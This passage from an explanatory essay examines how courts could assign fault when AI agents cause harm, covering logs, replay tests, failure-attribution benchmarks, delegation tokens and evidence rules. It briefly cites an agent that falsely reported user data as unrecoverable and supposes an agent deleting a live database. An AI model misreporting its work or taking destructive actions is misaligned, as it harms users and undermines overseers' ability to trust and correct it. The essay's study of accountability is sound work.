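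Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and the report agent might have written, "Large customers bought less, so I should check margins." Such text is useful evidence, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on it to work out what the agents were trying to do. But the model generates this text too, and it may leave out some of what influenced the action. Agents can also be wrong about plain facts, as when Replit's agent reported that Jason Lemkin's data was impossible to restore. A court should treat written reasoning like a witness statement and compare it with the tool calls.

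An experiment can give better evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restoring the system to a point before the disputed action, changing only the suspected cause, and comparing what the agent does next. Investigators could restart the report agent just after it read the customer records, 100 times with the real figures and 100 times with figures that show no drop. If it opened the finance database in 70 runs with the real figures and 5 with the altered ones, the drop very probably prompted the search. This test measures the agent's general tendency, so it can't prove what happened in the disputed case, but courts often have to rely on probabilities.

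### Can software find the decisive mistake?

An agent's log can run to thousands of steps, so researchers have tried to automate finding the step that caused a failure. The standard test is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, the software must identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

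People also find it hard to identify which agent and which step caused a failure. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, nearly half an hour on each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. In 2025 the best automated results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

Results improved a lot in 2026. For failures by agent teams assembled by software, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports identifying the right agent in 71.2% of cases and the right step in 55.2%. Guo and colleagues reached 66.7% and 54.0% by checking whether each agent had correctly used the information it received. Failures of Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, are harder to trace. Guo and colleagues identified the right agent in 58.6% of those cases and the right step in 31.0%, while *ReCast*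 (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.3% for the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports step accuracy about 3 to 4 percentage points higher than that of the earlier methods tested.

These methods therefore choose the wrong step in nearly half of the easier cases and about two-thirds of the harder ones. They are far too unreliable to decide who pays, but they could give an investigator a place to start. Guo and colleagues estimate that analysing 1,228 failed runs cost only about $1.90 in total.

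Scores are much higher when researchers plant an error in each run. ReCast found 91.4% of the planted errors in a newer collection, Who&When Pro. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that planted errors can be easy to find from clues unrelated to the mistake itself. For one agent system in that collection, a simple program that scored the words of each step in isolation found the error in all 311 runs. Models trained on the same runs also scored almost 100%, apparently because the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

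Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used replay to look for an action that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still achievable.

The answer also depends on how researchers define responsibility. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. If the mailing agent was supposed to check attachments for confidential data, the report agent would probably be responsible under the first definition and the mailing agent under the second. A court, however, can find both developers at fault.

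### Tying an agent to a person

A complete log is of limited use if nobody can tell whose agent acted. For example, if the report agent signed in with the sales manager's password, the email company's log would show the manager as the report's sender.

A delegation credential avoids this. When the manager starts the task, the wholesaler's login system could issue a digital token authorizing the report agent to send email on the manager's behalf until 5 p.m. The email service would check the token before accepting a message and record both names. If the report agent passed the job to the mailing agent, a new token would include that agent's name too. The tokens would prove who authorized the agents to send email, but not that the manager wanted this particular email sent.

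In February 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative and published a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a project to show how companies could use existing identity standards to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user who delegated the work, and record its actions. Its questions include how to make logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation.

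The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo (2026) still called the demonstration project "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk on 10 November. At first the project will cover agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore help the wholesaler with its own agents sooner than with a stranger's agent visiting its website.

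Several technical standards could supply parts of the record:

| Standard | What it provides | What an investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth and OpenID Connect | Tokens that establish who signed in and what access they granted | A log of what the agent did with the access |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic | A common way for agents to find and call tools, with OAuth for authorisation | A saved copy of each call and result |
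| Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google | A common way for agents from different companies to communicate | A saved copy of each handover |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents | A common format for tracing actions, tool calls and decisions | A company that records the traces, keeps them and hands them over |

MCP and A2A govern how messages travel, so using them does not by itself create an audit record. Someone still has to save the messages, along with the permissions and rule verdicts. Srinivasan argues that the tools already exist and that only a legal duty to use them is missing.

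### Should the law require logs?

Srinivasan wants regulators to require handover records that state which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company developed it. A common identity standard would let investigators verify the developer. Srinivasan points to automated trading and networks of connected devices, where investigators have repeatedly failed to work out who caused a chain of failures because nobody had built in a way to trace them.

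One objection to logging every step is cost, which depends heavily on how a company stores its logs. An agent's prompt grows at every step because it includes the earlier steps. If a job has 100 steps and each adds 10 kilobytes, saving the whole prompt every time takes 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 50,500 kilobytes. Saving only what is new takes 1,000 kilobytes and preserves the same information. A company that runs 10,000 such jobs a day would then store about 10 gigabytes a day instead of 505. Protecting the logs and searching them after an accident will probably cost more than storing them.

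Privacy is a more serious problem. A full log of the sales report would contain the negotiated prices, giving an attacker another place to steal them from. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an audit trail is itself a valuable asset that needs access controls and rules on how long to keep it. Customers choose zero data retention to keep their data out of the developer's hands. As a compromise, the wholesaler could keep the full log while the developer keeps only a hash of each entry. If the wholesaler later produced an altered log, its hashes would no longer match the developer's.

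That arrangement also helps with the defendant's control of the evidence. Haryanto proposes hashes to make tampering visible, but they offer little protection if one company holds both the log and the hashes, since it could change an entry and calculate a new hash. An outsider should therefore hold a copy of the hashes. Even then, hashes can't reveal an action that the company never logged. For handovers, both companies should keep a record, so that each record can fill gaps in the other and any disagreement is visible.

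Developers may also object that logs would reveal trade secrets, such as their standing instructions or safety rules. That risk justifies limiting who sees the logs, for example to the court and an independent expert, but is a poor reason to keep none. The tool calls and handovers contain most of what the customers need to know, and they reveal less about how the developer built its product.

### When the evidence is missing

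Courts already have ways to deal with evidence that only one side holds. In US federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it permanently loses them and meant to keep them from its opponent, the court may presume that they were unfavourable to the company. A formal demand does not always settle what a company must hand over. California, for example, has complained that OpenAI answered subpoenas with mostly public material.

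In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the defendant's premises onto a man in the street, and no witness could say why. The English court held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence, because barrels do not usually fall from buildings when people take care. A business that cannot explain why an agent deleted its live database could make a similar argument. The argument is weaker when several companies controlled the agent, or when agents sometimes cause that kind of harm despite reasonable care.

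The EU's Product Liability Directive requires developers to disclose only the evidence they have, so it needs an accompanying duty to record. How long records must be kept also matters, because the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems would not help a customer who discovers a leak in the seventh month.

A reasonable rule would place the burden of proof on whoever had a duty to keep the missing record, but only for the facts the record would have established. If the report agent's developer had to log the 14:10 handover and did not, the court should presume that its agent gave no warning, unless the developer can prove otherwise. The court should not also presume that the developer was responsible for the wholesaler's outdated mailing list. A small deployer should have to keep the logs its product provides but not build its own, so the developer should have to provide them.

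### Staging accidents with known causes

Researchers could test whether good records are enough by staging 100 leaks in a simulated company, each caused by a known fault, such as an outdated list, an excessive permission or a warning left out of a handover. They should plant the faults in the company's settings and messages, not in the agents' written reasoning, where planted errors can leave clues. Separate teams of investigators would then try to name the party at fault from complete logs, logs without handovers, or only the agents' final messages.

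If teams with complete logs named the right party in 90 of the 100 cases, the true rate would probably be between 83% and 94%, and courts could reasonably divide responsibility by fault wherever such logs exist. If those teams were often wrong or disagreed with one another, better logging would not make the fault-based views workable, and the case for making one party liable without proof of fault would be stronger. Regulators could also compare the three groups to decide which records to require.
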